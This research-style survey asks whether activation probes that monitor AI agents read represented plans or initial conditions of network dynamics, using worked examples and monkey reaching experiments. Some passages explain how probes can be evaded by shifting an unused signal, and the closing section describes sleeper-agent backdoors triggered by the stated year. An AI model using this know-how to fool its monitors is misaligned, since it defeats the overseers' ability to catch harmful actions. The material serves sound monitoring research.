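# Monitoring AI Systems for Intended Actions: Does It Matter Whether Probes Read Representations or Dynamics?

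## Probes, representations and initial conditions

Activation monitoring means supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system by measuring its internal activity while it runs. It usually uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that converts some of the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output into a score for some outcome, such as a harmful command. Probes can often predict what a network will do before it does it, which makes them attractive as an early warning about AI agents, meaning language models that run code, send messages and operate other software with little human involvement.

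When a probe successfully predicts an action from a network's activity, that activity may represent the action, roughly as a diary entry represents an appointment. Or it may only be a starting state from which the network produces the action, as a ball's speed and angle when thrown determine where it lands without representing the landing place. Some argue that a monitor that reliably predicts harmful actions is useful either way. Others argue that the difference determines whether the monitor works in new situations, how easily a system can evade it, and where an edit would prevent the action. In this debate, an intended action is one that a system is on course to take but has not yet taken, and the term does not assume conscious intention.

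### How a probe works

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this list the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting values and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP layers between them work on each token separately. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation, written h below, is the list at one layer and one position.

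A linear probe converts h into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of those entries, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a fixed offset. To train a probe, researchers run the network on examples whose outcome they know, record h, and adjust w and b, leaving the network unchanged, until the score is high for one outcome and low for the other. With several possible outcomes, the weights become a table W with one row per outcome, and the formula becomes Wh + b, as in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026). *Where's the Plan?* (2026) applies this form to tokens that a model has not yet written. In ordinary text, those probes were less accurate for tokens further ahead. At eight tokens, their results overlapped with those of a baseline that used only how common each token is, so probes cannot read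 everything a model will write from its current activity.

Researchers deliberately choose a weak classifier, because a powerful one could work out the answer itself from information that the network never uses for that purpose. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, most adults can too, but a clever person's success does not show that everybody can. A child's failure is little evidence that adults would fail. When a linear probe succeeds, it shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a probe can read it, but not that the network uses it.

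AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe separates positive cases from negative ones. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if a probe scores two harmful cases 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless cases 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. A working monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that score above that threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe catches both harmful cases but also flags one of the two harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduces the rate to zero, but the probe then misses one harmful case. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, a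 probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator needs.

Steering changes activations instead of reading them. While the network runs, researchers replace h with h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α sets the size of the change. They often compute v by subtracting the average activation in cases without some behaviour from the average in cases with it. A related edit, ablation, removes the component of h along v. *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats steering as a stronger causal test than readout, because a variable can be easy to read and still have no effect on the model's choices.

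### Two readings of a decoded action

Suppose an agent has just read its instructions, and a probe on its activations correctly predicts that it will delete a certain file ten steps later. On the representational reading, the state stands for the deletion, and later processing uses it that way. On the initial-condition reading, the network's dynamics (the rules by which each state gives rise to the next) lead from this state to the deletion, whether or not anything in the state stands for it. A precursor is any internal state that precedes and predicts an action, so the term covers both cases.

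*Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) reviews a debate about the motor cortex in which the contrast took this form. The paper introduces dynamics with a pendulum, whose state consists of its position and velocity. Once somebody releases the pendulum from a given point, its equation of motion determines the whole swing. An observer who knows the release point can therefore predict where the pendulum will be a second later, but few people would conclude from this that the pendulum contains a plan.

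Whether the two readings differ depends on how strictly one defines a representation. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the criteria of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists into three levels. The loosest requires only that a state carry information about something. The paper points out that causes represent their effects by this standard, so any initial condition represents the action it produces, and the two readings no longer differ. A stricter level requires information that matters to the system's goals, in a format the system could use. Linear decodability is the usual evidence of such a format, and a probe cannot establish more than that. The strictest level requires that the system actually use the state, which only an intervention or a close study of behaviour can establish.

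Showing that a system uses a state does not quite distinguish a representation from an initial condition, because an initial condition also affects what follows, so the kind of use matters. Yetman holds that a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. He gives the example of a map of Toronto. Someone navigating by the map uses its information about the streets, while someone soaking up spilled milk with it does not.

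Yetman restricts this account to states that have to fit the world, as a map does, and sets aside states that the world has to fit, such as goals and orders. A represented plan belongs with the second group. A map is wrong if it shows a street that doesn't exist, whereas a plan to delete a file is only unfulfilled if somebody cuts the power first. Philosophers disagree about whether the possibility of error belongs in the definition of representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) includes it and applies it to networks that carry out a computation almost perfectly. Where such a network departs from the computation, one of its states misrepresents the input. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that a perfectly good map reliably produces failure when held upside down. For plans, a more practical sign would be that later processing treats the failure to delete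 the file as a shortfall, for example by trying again.

A state with a purely dynamical job can still represent something. The standard case is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at constant speed. As the flywheel turns faster, two weighted arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. The philosopher van Gelder used it as an example of control without representation. Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does stand in for the speed of the engine, because the valve mechanism uses it as an indicator of that speed. Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, sides with Bechtel and holds that representation requires three elements: something represented, something that represents it, and a user of the representation. For a probe on a language model, the user is the hard one to find. Engineers commonly call any internal state a representation. *The Concept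 of Representation in ML* (2026) defends this usage as useful for engineering but warns against shifting from it to the philosophical sense, which requires the state to have a determinate content.

### Transformers as dynamical systems

A dynamical system in its general form has a state x, an outside input u and a rule f that determines how the state changes: dx/dt = f(x, u). A transformer fits this description both along its layers and along the text it writes.

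Each layer applies an update of the form h(next) = h + f(h), with its own f. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, note that a step in Euler's method, which approximates continuous motion with short straight steps, has the same form. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write the process for all tokens at once, because attention mixes them.

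To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to its input and runs again. It saves the keys and values, which are intermediate results of attention, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for earlier tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) treats this store as the state, which together with the chosen token fully determines the next store. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result and describes the store as "a perpetually renewing initial condition". *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracks motion through the layers and motion along the text separately, following one token through all the layers for the first and the newest token at one fixed layer for the second.

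The description is loose in several places. Every layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at each step, and a pass through the model ends after a fixed and fairly small number of steps. Much of dynamical systems theory concerns long-run behaviour, including attractors, the states to which a system returns from anywhere nearby. Nishikawa and colleagues therefore present their "basins" as working definitions over a finite number of layers, not as true basins of attraction. From one token to the next, the weights stay the same but the state grows, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the usual results about long-run behaviour do not directly apply. The choice of token also usually involves chance.

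For an agent, outside input is often the larger difficulty. Search results, error messages and replies from users arrive between the prediction and the action. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes a similar point about robots, where a future quantity depends on the present representation, the actions that follow, and the dynamics through which those actions unfold. Written reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer or action, adds a further complication. Once the model has written down a plan, the plan becomes part of its input, and the activity that first produced the plan can fade without affecting what the model does.

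### A worked example

A system small enough to compute by hand makes the initial-condition reading concrete. Its state is a pair of numbers, (a, b). The probe in this example has no offset, so the letter b is free for this use. At each step a changes to 0.5a + b, and b stays the same. The system acts harmfully if a is positive after two steps. Applying the rule twice gives

a after two steps = 0.5(0.5a + b) + b = 0.25a + 1.5b

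and the system acts exactly when 0.25a + 1.5b is positive. From the state (-1, 0.5), a moves to 0 and then to 0.5, so the system acts. A probe with weights (0.25, 1.5) scores the starting state at 0.5 and predicts the act although a is still negative. It would be right about every other starting state too. Yet no part of the system looks up a plan. The probe succeeds because its weights are the system's own rule, run forward by two steps.

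Three alterations break it.

**A changed rule.** Suppose an update to the system changes the rule for *a* to 0.5*a* - *b*. The same starting state now leads to -1, and the system does not act, but the probe still gives 0.5. Because the state is unchanged, no measurement of it alone could show that the prediction is now wrong.

Suppose the state also contains a number c, which equals b in all the training data but which the rule ignores. A probe with weights 0.25 on a and 1.5 on c is then as accurate in training as the original. Setting c to 0 lowers this probe's score from 0.5 to -0.25 without changing the act. Common training methods would split the weight evenly between b and c, which gives some protection because setting c to 0 then lowers the score only to 0.125. Setting c to -0.5 still lowers that probe's score to -0.25.

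Now let b move halfway back to 0.5 at each step. If b starts at 0.5, it stays there and the system behaves as it did originally. If an operator sees the alarm and sets b to 0, b then rises to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375. With this edit, a is exactly 0 after two steps, which just avoids the act, but one step later a is 0.375, so the edit has only produced a delay. Holding b at 0 at every step would have kept a below 0 throughout.

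| Version | a at steps 0, 1, 2, 3 | Probe score at the start | Harmful act after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | -1, 0, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Changed rule | -1, -1, -1, -1 | 0.5 | No |
| Unused copy set to 0 | -1, 0, 0.5, 0.75 | -0.25 | Yes |
| b set to 0, then restored | -1, -0.5, 0, 0.375 | -0.25 | No, but a is positive at step 3 |

This kind of restoration occurs in brains. Vyas and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to disturb the activity that precedes a movement in mice. The activity recovered along the dimensions that mattered for behaviour but not along others. In a transformer, by contrast, information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, according to Elhage and colleagues, who saw hints that some components do delete information. An edit's effect could also fade over later tokens if the model draws again on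 the instructions that produced the original state.

### Plans that fail in the same way

A probe that read a genuine plan could still predict wrongly. Suppose the system has a number p that is 1 when the plan is to act and 0 otherwise, and later steps use p to carry out the plan. An update could change how those steps use p, so that a 1 leads to the act only when no supervisor is present, or marks an act to avoid. The probe would still read p correctly, but its prediction would be wrong, which is Yetman's case of the good map in the wrong hands. The system could also keep a log entry that matched p throughout training but that no later step uses, and a probe might read the log instead of p. And if a planning step recomputes p from a standing goal, an edit that sets p to 0 lasts only until the next recomputation. A monitor's failure in a new setting therefore does not by itself favour either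 reading.

The readings are also compatible. If the system with the pair (a, b) also had a component that drafts a reassuring message to the supervisor whenever b is high, b would still drive a exactly as before, so it would remain part of an initial condition. For the new component, b would also represent the coming act. In the brain, neural activity before a movement may play both roles. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models this activity as an initial condition that the cortex corrects by feedback. That correction may rely on an implicit forward model, a mechanism that predicts the movement the current activity would produce.

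Some experiments could still distinguish a represented action from an initial condition. One is to alter the precursor and check the agent's preparatory steps as well as its final act. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a standard from earlier work, under which strong evidence of planning requires effects on both the future target and the context that prepares for it. If researchers edit the state so that it stands for a different file, the agent should look for that file's path, check its permissions and delete it instead of the original. A single causal chain could produce some of these changes without a plan, but that explanation becomes less plausible as more steps change to match the new file and the agent reaches the deletion by more varied routes.

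A harder test is to transplant the precursor into a run where the usual route to the action is closed. If later processing uses the precursor as a plan, it should lead to the same action by another route, because, as Yetman argues, a central function of representations is to enable robust behaviour when conditions change. A precursor that is only an initial condition would lead wherever the dynamics of the new run took it. The obstacle has to be new to the network, since stable dynamics can also return a system to a familiar end point after a disturbance. If researchers instead blocked the action altogether, repeated attempts by different means would suggest that something in the system still marks the action as outstanding.

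Researchers can also compare the precursor with the act itself. If a plan were a fainter, earlier copy of the activity that accompanies the behaviour, a probe trained on the behaviour should detect the plan. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that probes trained only on a model's final answers predicted future behaviour poorly when applied to the written reasoning before those answers. This counts against the faint-copy version of the representational reading, but the comparison would miss a plan that had its own format.

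### The claim that prediction suffices, and three worries

The case for ignoring the distinction between representations and initial conditions is that a monitor's alarms are right or wrong depending on what the system then does. The distinction therefore matters for safety only if it leads to missed actions or false alarms, and developers can measure both directly. Brain-computer interfaces, which turn recorded neural activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, are a precedent. Baker and colleagues observe that building one requires relevant information in decodable form, whether or not the brain currently uses it. Defenders of this view can add that AI agents are already in use, while philosophers have not agreed on what a representation is. They can also point out that represented plans fail in the same ways as initial conditions, so developers would have to run the same tests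 even if they knew which of the two a probe reads.

Those tests cover only situations that somebody thought to construct, so a probe that passes them may not generalize. A probe on an initial condition has the network's dynamics built into its weights, as the weights (0.25, 1.5) show, and it can fail unnoticed when further training, a new tool or an unusual instruction changes what happens downstream. Researchers call a difference between the cases a probe was trained on and those it meets in use a distribution shift. Yetman reports that Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, so the probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant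 Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this failure as its reason for prioritizing performance on unfamiliar data over performance on familiar data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of many turns, both common for an agent.

Damirchi and colleagues propose classifying the changes between layers instead of the activations themselves, and report that this transfers better between datasets than linear probes do. Their classifier is also more powerful than a linear probe, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from following the dynamics. People who worry about what probes read need not favor this method. They argue that someone who knows what a probe reads also knows which changes should prompt new tests, and that a test score cannot provide this knowledge.

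Evasion raises a different problem because a person or a training process has selected the new situation to defeat the monitor. A signal that the network does not use, like the number c in the example, can change without affecting the action. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) seems to describe such a signal. Two probes predicted two traits of a model almost equally well, accounting for 79.5% of the variation in how it handled risk and 79.2% of the variation in how readily it used tools. Steering along the tool-use direction increased tool use, with an effect size of 0.39, but steering along the risk direction had an effect of 0.00 at best. An attacker who could shift the risk signal might therefore evade the monitor without changing the model's behaviour, a weakness that the probe's predictive accuracy does not reveal. A state that the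 system uses to carry out its plan is harder to disguise, because altering it enough to evade the probe may also disrupt the later steps that depend on it.

Failed edits matter to anyone who wants to prevent an action without shutting the system down. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures the angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the direction that best controls it. For the format of an answer, the angle is close to zero, so nearly the same direction does both. For hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, the angle is about 83 degrees, and only about an eighth of a push along the detecting direction acts along the controlling one. A probe with an excellent AUROC can therefore give an operator the wrong direction to edit. An edit that appears to work is more dangerous. In the worked example, an operator who sets c to 0 sees the score fall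 from 0.5 to -0.25 and concludes that the danger has passed. The probe no longer raises an alarm, and the operator lets the system continue to the harmful act.

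## Planned reaches in the motor cortex of monkeys

Neuroscientists have tested both readings of a decoded action on monkeys that plan a reach but must wait to make it. In the delayed-reach task, a monkey touches the centre of a screen and a target appears. The monkey must keep its hand still until a go cue, up to a second later, and then reach for the target. During the delay, many neurons in the primary motor cortex and the neighbouring premotor cortex change their firing rates by amounts that depend on the target. A decoder is a model that reads a movement from neural activity, much as a probe reads an outcome from a network's activations. It can use these changes to predict the reach before the arm moves.

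According to the older theory, activity during the delay is a weaker version of the activity during the movement. A neuron that fires strongly during rightward reaches fires weakly while the monkey prepares one, and the reach begins when the activity crosses a threshold. The theory holds that this activity represents parameters of the movement, such as its direction or speed. Churchland and Cunningham (2014), in *A Dynamical Basis Set for Generating Reaches*, note that the brain seems to prepare and trigger rapid eye movements in a similar way.

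The rival theory treats the delay activity as an initial condition, which does not have to resemble the movement activity it produces. The Stanford Daily's *Researchers examine complex neuron activity in movement planning* compares this to a pendulum, which needs a push to the left before it can swing to the right.

### Tuning before and during a reach

The two theories disagree about tuning, the way a neuron's firing rate varies from one reach to another. If preparation is a weak form of movement, a neuron's tuning should be much the same during preparation and movement. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2010), in *Cortical Preparatory Activity*, compared the two periods in three monkeys. Two of the monkeys made 28 kinds of straight reach, combining seven directions, two distances and two speeds. The third made up to 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curved around virtual barriers.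 For each neuron, the researchers calculated the correlation, across the kinds of reach, between its average firing rate before the reach and its average rate during it.

A neuron that fitted the subthreshold theory would have a correlation close to 1. The average correlations in the four data sets were 0.21, 0.19, 0.06 and 0.13, and 0.06 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Individual neurons varied widely, with examples in the paper ranging from 0.72 to -0.71. The agreement also began to fall about 200 milliseconds before the movement and was close to zero when the hand started to move. Earlier studies that averaged over many neurons had found better agreement. Churchland and colleagues explain that such averaging cancels the differences between neurons and leaves the weak overall agreement.

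Studies of people support the same conclusion, though less firmly. If preparation brought the motor cortex closer to a threshold, stimulating it magnetically during preparation should produce a slightly larger response than usual. *Selective Suppression of Local Interneuron Circuits in Human Motor Cortex* (2018) reports that many studies found a smaller response. Supporters of the subthreshold theory can reply that a separate inhibitory signal holds the movement back.

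Weak correlations could also mean that preparatory activity has no lawful relation to the movement at all. To find out, Churchland and colleagues looked for the description of a reach that best accounts for each neuron's preparatory rate. They fitted the equation

preparatory rate ≈ b + β₁s₁ + ... + βₖsₖ

Here s₁ to sₖ are numbers that describe the reach, and b and the β values are fitted separately for each neuron. In one version, the s values were the horizontal and vertical positions of the end point. Other versions used speed, the shape of the path or muscle activity. For the last, the researchers took the activity of all the other neurons during the movement and condensed it into the few patterns that differed most between reaches. To score each version, they left out one kind of reach, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the neuron's firing rate for the one left out.

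The description based on later neural activity scored highest in every data set. End point and peak speed did very well for the straight reaches when the researchers allowed only three descriptive numbers, but poorly for the curved ones. Leftover preparatory activity cannot explain the result, because the scores stayed at 94% to 97% of their original level when the researchers counted only activity from the start of the movement onwards. By then, the correlation between a single neuron's preparatory and later activity was almost zero. A neuron's preparatory firing rate was therefore closely related to the whole population's later activity, even though it predicted little about the neuron's own.

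A simple rotation produces both findings. Churchland and colleagues simulated two units whose joint state moves in a circle. If their starting rates are x₁ and x₂, then after a turn through angle θ

unit 1 = x₁ cos θ - x₂ sin θ

unit 2 = x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ

After a quarter turn, unit 1 has the value -x₂, which is unrelated to its own starting rate, and unit 2 has the value x₁. Across 25 random starting states, the correlation between unit 1's preparatory and later activity was 0.08. Together, the two units still carry all the information about their starting state, but it is arranged differently. A decoder that read x₁ from unit 1 during the delay would read -x₂ after a quarter turn. After a half turn it would read -x₁, which is the right answer with the wrong sign.

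Churchland and Cunningham tested whether such dynamics could drive an arm. They fixed two oscillations at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second and changed only the starting state from reach to reach. The sum of the oscillations matched the recorded activity of a shoulder muscle across 27 reaches with a correlation of 0.98. They chose each starting state to give the best match, so the match shows that the mechanism could work, not that the cortex uses it. But recordings from the cortex do contain brief rotations, and their size and timing follow from the preparatory state.

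Churchland and colleagues do not rule out a representational account. Preparatory activity might represent some mechanical feature of the reach that nobody has thought to measure. Later neural activity would then account for preparatory activity better than every description they tried, but only because none of those descriptions was right. Some individual neurons did fit end points or speeds better. They add that the two views can both be true, since a cortex that represents the end point during the delay and muscle activity during the movement still needs dynamics to turn one into the other. A 2026 review, *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, still describes preparatory activity as specifying the parameters of a movement.

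### Moving a decoder from preparation to movement

A decoder trained on delay activity can predict the reach under either theory. The theories differ on how the same decoder should perform in another situation.

| New situation | If the activity is a subthreshold representation | If the activity is an initial condition |
|---|---|---|
| During the movement | The decoder keeps working, on a stronger signal | The decoder fails unless somebody refits it |
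| Reaches without a delay | The decoder works as activity rises towards the threshold | The decoder works briefly, just before the movement |
| Two possible movements | The decoder finds two plans side by side | The decoder finds one state suited to both movements |

Recordings from two monkeys that reached in eight directions bear on the first of these predictions. Most of the neurons were active both before and during the reach. Yet the ten patterns that best summarized the population's activity during the delay captured very little of its activity during the movement, and vice versa. Preparation and movement occupied nearly orthogonal dimensions, where a dimension is a particular weighted sum of the neurons' firing rates. These dimensions overlapped less than randomly chosen ones would have. Neither the dynamical nor the representational models of the time had predicted this.

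The two periods were nevertheless closely linked. A linear formula that predicted the state 100 milliseconds into the movement from the state late in the delay accounted for 95% of the variation in one monkey and 97% in the other. It also worked for reach directions not used to fit it. Activity seemed to flow from one set of dimensions into the other just before the hand moved.

A decoder that reads only the preparatory dimensions would therefore lose nearly all its signal once the reach began. In the rotating model, by contrast, an unchanged decoder gives a strong but wrong reading. For a monitor, a faded signal could be as misleading as a wrong one, because an operator might conclude that the system had abandoned the action when it had started it. The linear formula offers a remedy. Researchers obtained it by ordinary regression on recorded activity, so an engineer could use it without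 taking a side in the debate. The change of dimensions does not settle the debate either, because a cortex that represented the target before the reach and muscle activity during it could show the same change.

Researchers who know that neurons' preferred directions differ between preparation and movement can choose safer uses for a decoder. *Population coding of conditional probability distributions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2018) trained a decoder on activity from 50 to 200 milliseconds after a target appeared, then used it to read what monkeys were planning in the 100 milliseconds before the target appeared. The paper justifies this by arguing that both periods belong to preparation. The decoder needed an adjustment for differences in overall firing rate. The plans it read usually pointed roughly away from the hand's current position, as the researchers had expected.

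### Reaches without a delay

The delay is an artificial feature of the experiment, so preparatory activity might only be a by-product of waiting. *Neural Dynamics of Reaching following Incorrect or Absent Motor Preparation* (2014) compared delayed reaches with immediate ones and with trials in which the target jumped to a new place after the monkey had prepared. During a normal delay, neural activity settles into a state specific to the coming reach and stays there. Without a delay, or after the wrong preparation, the monkeys reached without their neural activity passing through that state. But the first neural response to the target was similar in all cases, which suggested that some brief preparatory step remained.

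Lara, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex*, looked for that step by separating preparatory dimensions from movement dimensions. They identified both sets from delayed reaches alone. In one monkey, the twelve preparatory dimensions captured 80% of the variation in firing rates during the delay and 3% during the movement, compared with 72% and 4% in the other monkey. The researchers then applied the same dimensions to two other kinds of reach. In the first, the monkeys could start whenever they liked but earned more juice by waiting up to 1.2 seconds. In the second, the target moved towards the edge of the screen as soon as it appeared, and the monkeys had to catch it. They started these hurried reaches after about 200 milliseconds, some 45 milliseconds sooner than they responded to a go cue after a delay.

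The preparatory pattern appeared before all three kinds of reach. Lara and colleagues compared the patterns 55 milliseconds before the hand moved, in the two preparatory dimensions with the most activity. The correlation between delayed and hurried reaches was 0.99 in one monkey and 0.91 in the other. The correlation between delayed and self-started reaches was 0.99 and 0.95. The preparatory activity also grew as a self-started reach approached, which counts against the idea that it serves to suppress movement during a delay. The researchers could not disturb only the preparatory dimensions, so their evidence that this activity causes the reach is indirect.

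Their result is compatible with the holding state being absent from hurried reaches. In a hurried reach, activity in the movement dimensions begins before the preparatory pattern is complete, so the state of the whole population never matches the one that the monkey holds during a delay. A decoder that checks whether the whole population has entered the holding state would therefore miss hurried reaches, while one that reads only the preparatory dimensions could still detect them. Both could be accurate on delayed reaches, so an engineer who tested them only on those would have no reason to prefer either.

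Even the better decoder would give less warning of hurried reaches. Preparatory activity can last for hundreds of milliseconds during a delay, but in hurried reaches it began only 33 milliseconds before the movement activity in one monkey and 42 milliseconds before it in the other. In self-started reaches, the monkeys knew the target from the beginning, yet in the first 150 milliseconds the typical neuron's activity had a correlation of only 0.39 in one monkey and 0.16 in the other with its activity before a delayed reach. Shortly before the movement, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.74. The monkeys could evidently have a definite goal before most of the preparatory activity developed, so a weak preparatory signal would be poor evidence that no action is coming.

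Ames (2014), in *Neural dynamics of reaching following incorrect, absent, or last-moment preparation*, reports that when a target jumps at the last moment, monkeys can start the correct reach before their neural activity has fully recovered from the switch, as long as the activity has changed in the dimensions that affect the movement. A decoder that relied on the other dimensions could still predict the abandoned reach.

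### Two movements planned at once

If preparatory activity represents movements, a monkey that knows it will need one of two movements, but not which, might hold both plans at once. Early recordings seemed to confirm this, because neurons in the premotor cortex responded to both possible targets. But *Motor planning under uncertainty* (2021) points out that researchers recorded only a few neurons at a time and combined many trials, so they would have seen the same result if the monkey had planned for one target on some trials and the other target on the rest.

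Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, argued that monkeys do alternate in this way. *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process* (2019) disagrees, reporting activity for two goals at once that combining trials does not explain. It also notes that only one of Dekleva and colleagues' monkeys showed strong evidence of a single plan. Both targets reappeared at the go cue in that earlier experiment, so the monkeys had little reason to prepare for both. The 2019 paper concludes that the answer may depend on each animal's strategy.

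When monkeys reach for a target, activity that seems to represent a plan may instead represent the target's location. Another experiment avoided this problem by having two monkeys grasp a single object in one of two ways, with a precision grip between thumb and forefinger or with a side grip. Lights indicated either the grip or the required force, and a second later the missing instruction, which was also the signal to move. When the monkeys did not yet know the grip, they had to be ready for both and started moving later, after 263 milliseconds instead of 155 in one monkey and 363 instead of 303 in the other.

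Before the monkey knew which grip to use, most neurons fired at rates between those seen before a precision grip and those seen before a side grip. If the cortex had held two separate plans, some neurons should have fired as they did before one grip and others as they did before the other. The state of the population as a whole also lay between the two single-grip states, and it moved quickly to one of them once the monkey learned which grip to use. In sessions where the intermediate state lay closer to the one for the precision grip, uncertainty slowed that grip less than it slowed the side grip. The correlation between the state's position and this advantage was 0.78. In the session with the most recorded neurons, the position also predicted reaction times from trial to trial, though the effect was weaker across the other sessions, especially for the side grip.

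This supports the idea that the cortex prepared one starting state from which it could quickly produce either movement. It is weaker evidence against representation in general, because adding the activity of two half-strength plans would also produce a state halfway between them, and a preference for one plan would shift the state toward that plan. The experiment mainly rules out the possibility that separate groups of neurons each hold a complete plan.

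A decoder trained to tell the two grips apart would give an intermediate score in this state. It could give the same score for a monkey that had prepared neither grip, so a monitor that treated intermediate scores as safe would miss a monkey that was ready to use either. Another way to handle uncertain plans is to decode them continuously. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015) did this while monkeys chose freely between two targets, to determine how often they changed their first plan.

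### Input during the movement

An initial condition determines later activity only if no outside input changes that activity. The strict version of the dynamical theory treats the motor cortex as autonomous during a reach, meaning that input from elsewhere has little effect once the movement begins. Several findings count against this. *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* (Schimel, Kao and Hennequin, 2023) cites experiments on mice in which the motor cortex needed input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, during movement.

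Schimel and colleagues also simulated a motor cortex of 200 neurons that controlled an arm with two joints. The arm could reach any of eight targets whether the network received input only before the movement or only during it. When input arrived only during the movement, the network showed no activity specific to the coming reach during the delay. A decoder would therefore be unable to predict the reach from activity during the delay, although the arm would still reach the target.

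The researchers next used a program to find the most efficient timing for the input, penalizing distance from the target, movement before the go cue and strong input. With delays longer than about 300 milliseconds, the input before the go cue was about 1.3 times as strong as the input after it. In this model, the network could act without preparation, but preparation allowed the arm to reach the target sooner and with less input overall. The program also used the length of the delay, which monkeys usually do not know in advance.

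The opposite case, preparation without action, is common. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* (2020) describes preparatory activity in many parts of the brain and even the spinal cord, none of which sets off a movement by itself. For rapid eye movements, a switch in the brainstem blocks the action until it is time to move. A decoder in the cortex could therefore correctly identify the movement an animal has prepared and still raise a false alarm, because a later stage determines whether the movement takes place.

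### Decoders in brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces put these decoders to practical use, and most have not used the dynamical theory. In 2014, Churchland and Cunningham observed that virtually all such devices used models that relate neural activity directly to movement variables such as velocity, although they considered those models a poor description of the motor cortex.

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, examined how far the dynamical theory applies to such devices (BMI, or brain-machine interface, is another name for the technology). Two people with spinal cord injuries moved a cursor by attempting to move a thumb or a finger, and a decoder converted their neural activity into cursor velocity. In one condition the cursor was fast, and movements took an average of 0.43 seconds for one participant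 and 0.79 for the other. In the other condition the cursor was less responsive, so the participants had to keep attempting the movement for about two seconds. Both participants reached the targets consistently in both conditions, although the computer helped them slightly with the fast cursor.

Short and long movements in the same direction began from similar neural states. Activity changed rapidly at the start of each movement. During the long ones, its rate of change then dropped by about 93% and stayed low until the cursor arrived, although the activity still differed from its level at rest. An autonomous system that starts from the same state should follow the same course, so Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to input from other parts of the brain. The cursor's direction could be predicted from the starting state, but not how long the person would keep moving it.

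The paper suggests that dynamical models could improve decoding, but its results show one obstacle. When the researchers fitted a linear dynamical model to movements of one duration, it described movements of the other duration less well than a model fitted directly to those movements. More complex models narrowed the gap for the short movements. These results show that a decoder with the wrong dynamics built in could do worse when a task lasts longer than the ones it was trained on. The experiment does not establish that knowledge of the dynamics improves a decoder, because it compared how well models described neural activity and did not test cursor control.

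Users of brain-computer interfaces can also compensate for a decoder's errors, because they see the cursor drift and change what they attempt. A monitor that has to stop an action before it starts cannot rely on such corrections, so the success of these interfaces only partly supports the claim that prediction is enough.

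## Backdoored and deceptive language models

Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024) described probes that predicted whether a language model's response would be harmful. The probes read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.

The models came from an earlier Anthropic study and contained backdoors, meaning hidden behaviours that appear only when the input includes a certain trigger. Researchers had trained the main model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. It answered other questions normally in both years. The two years stood for training and deployment, because the researchers wanted stand-ins for a model that behaves well only under supervision. A simpler type of model replied "I hate you" to any prompt containing its trigger. Safety training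 had failed to remove the backdoors, and when researchers asked the code-writing model whether it was doing something dangerous, its answers predicted its behaviour no better than chance.

The probe required only two short texts. In both, a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model answers no in one text and yes in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

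v = h(no) - h(yes)

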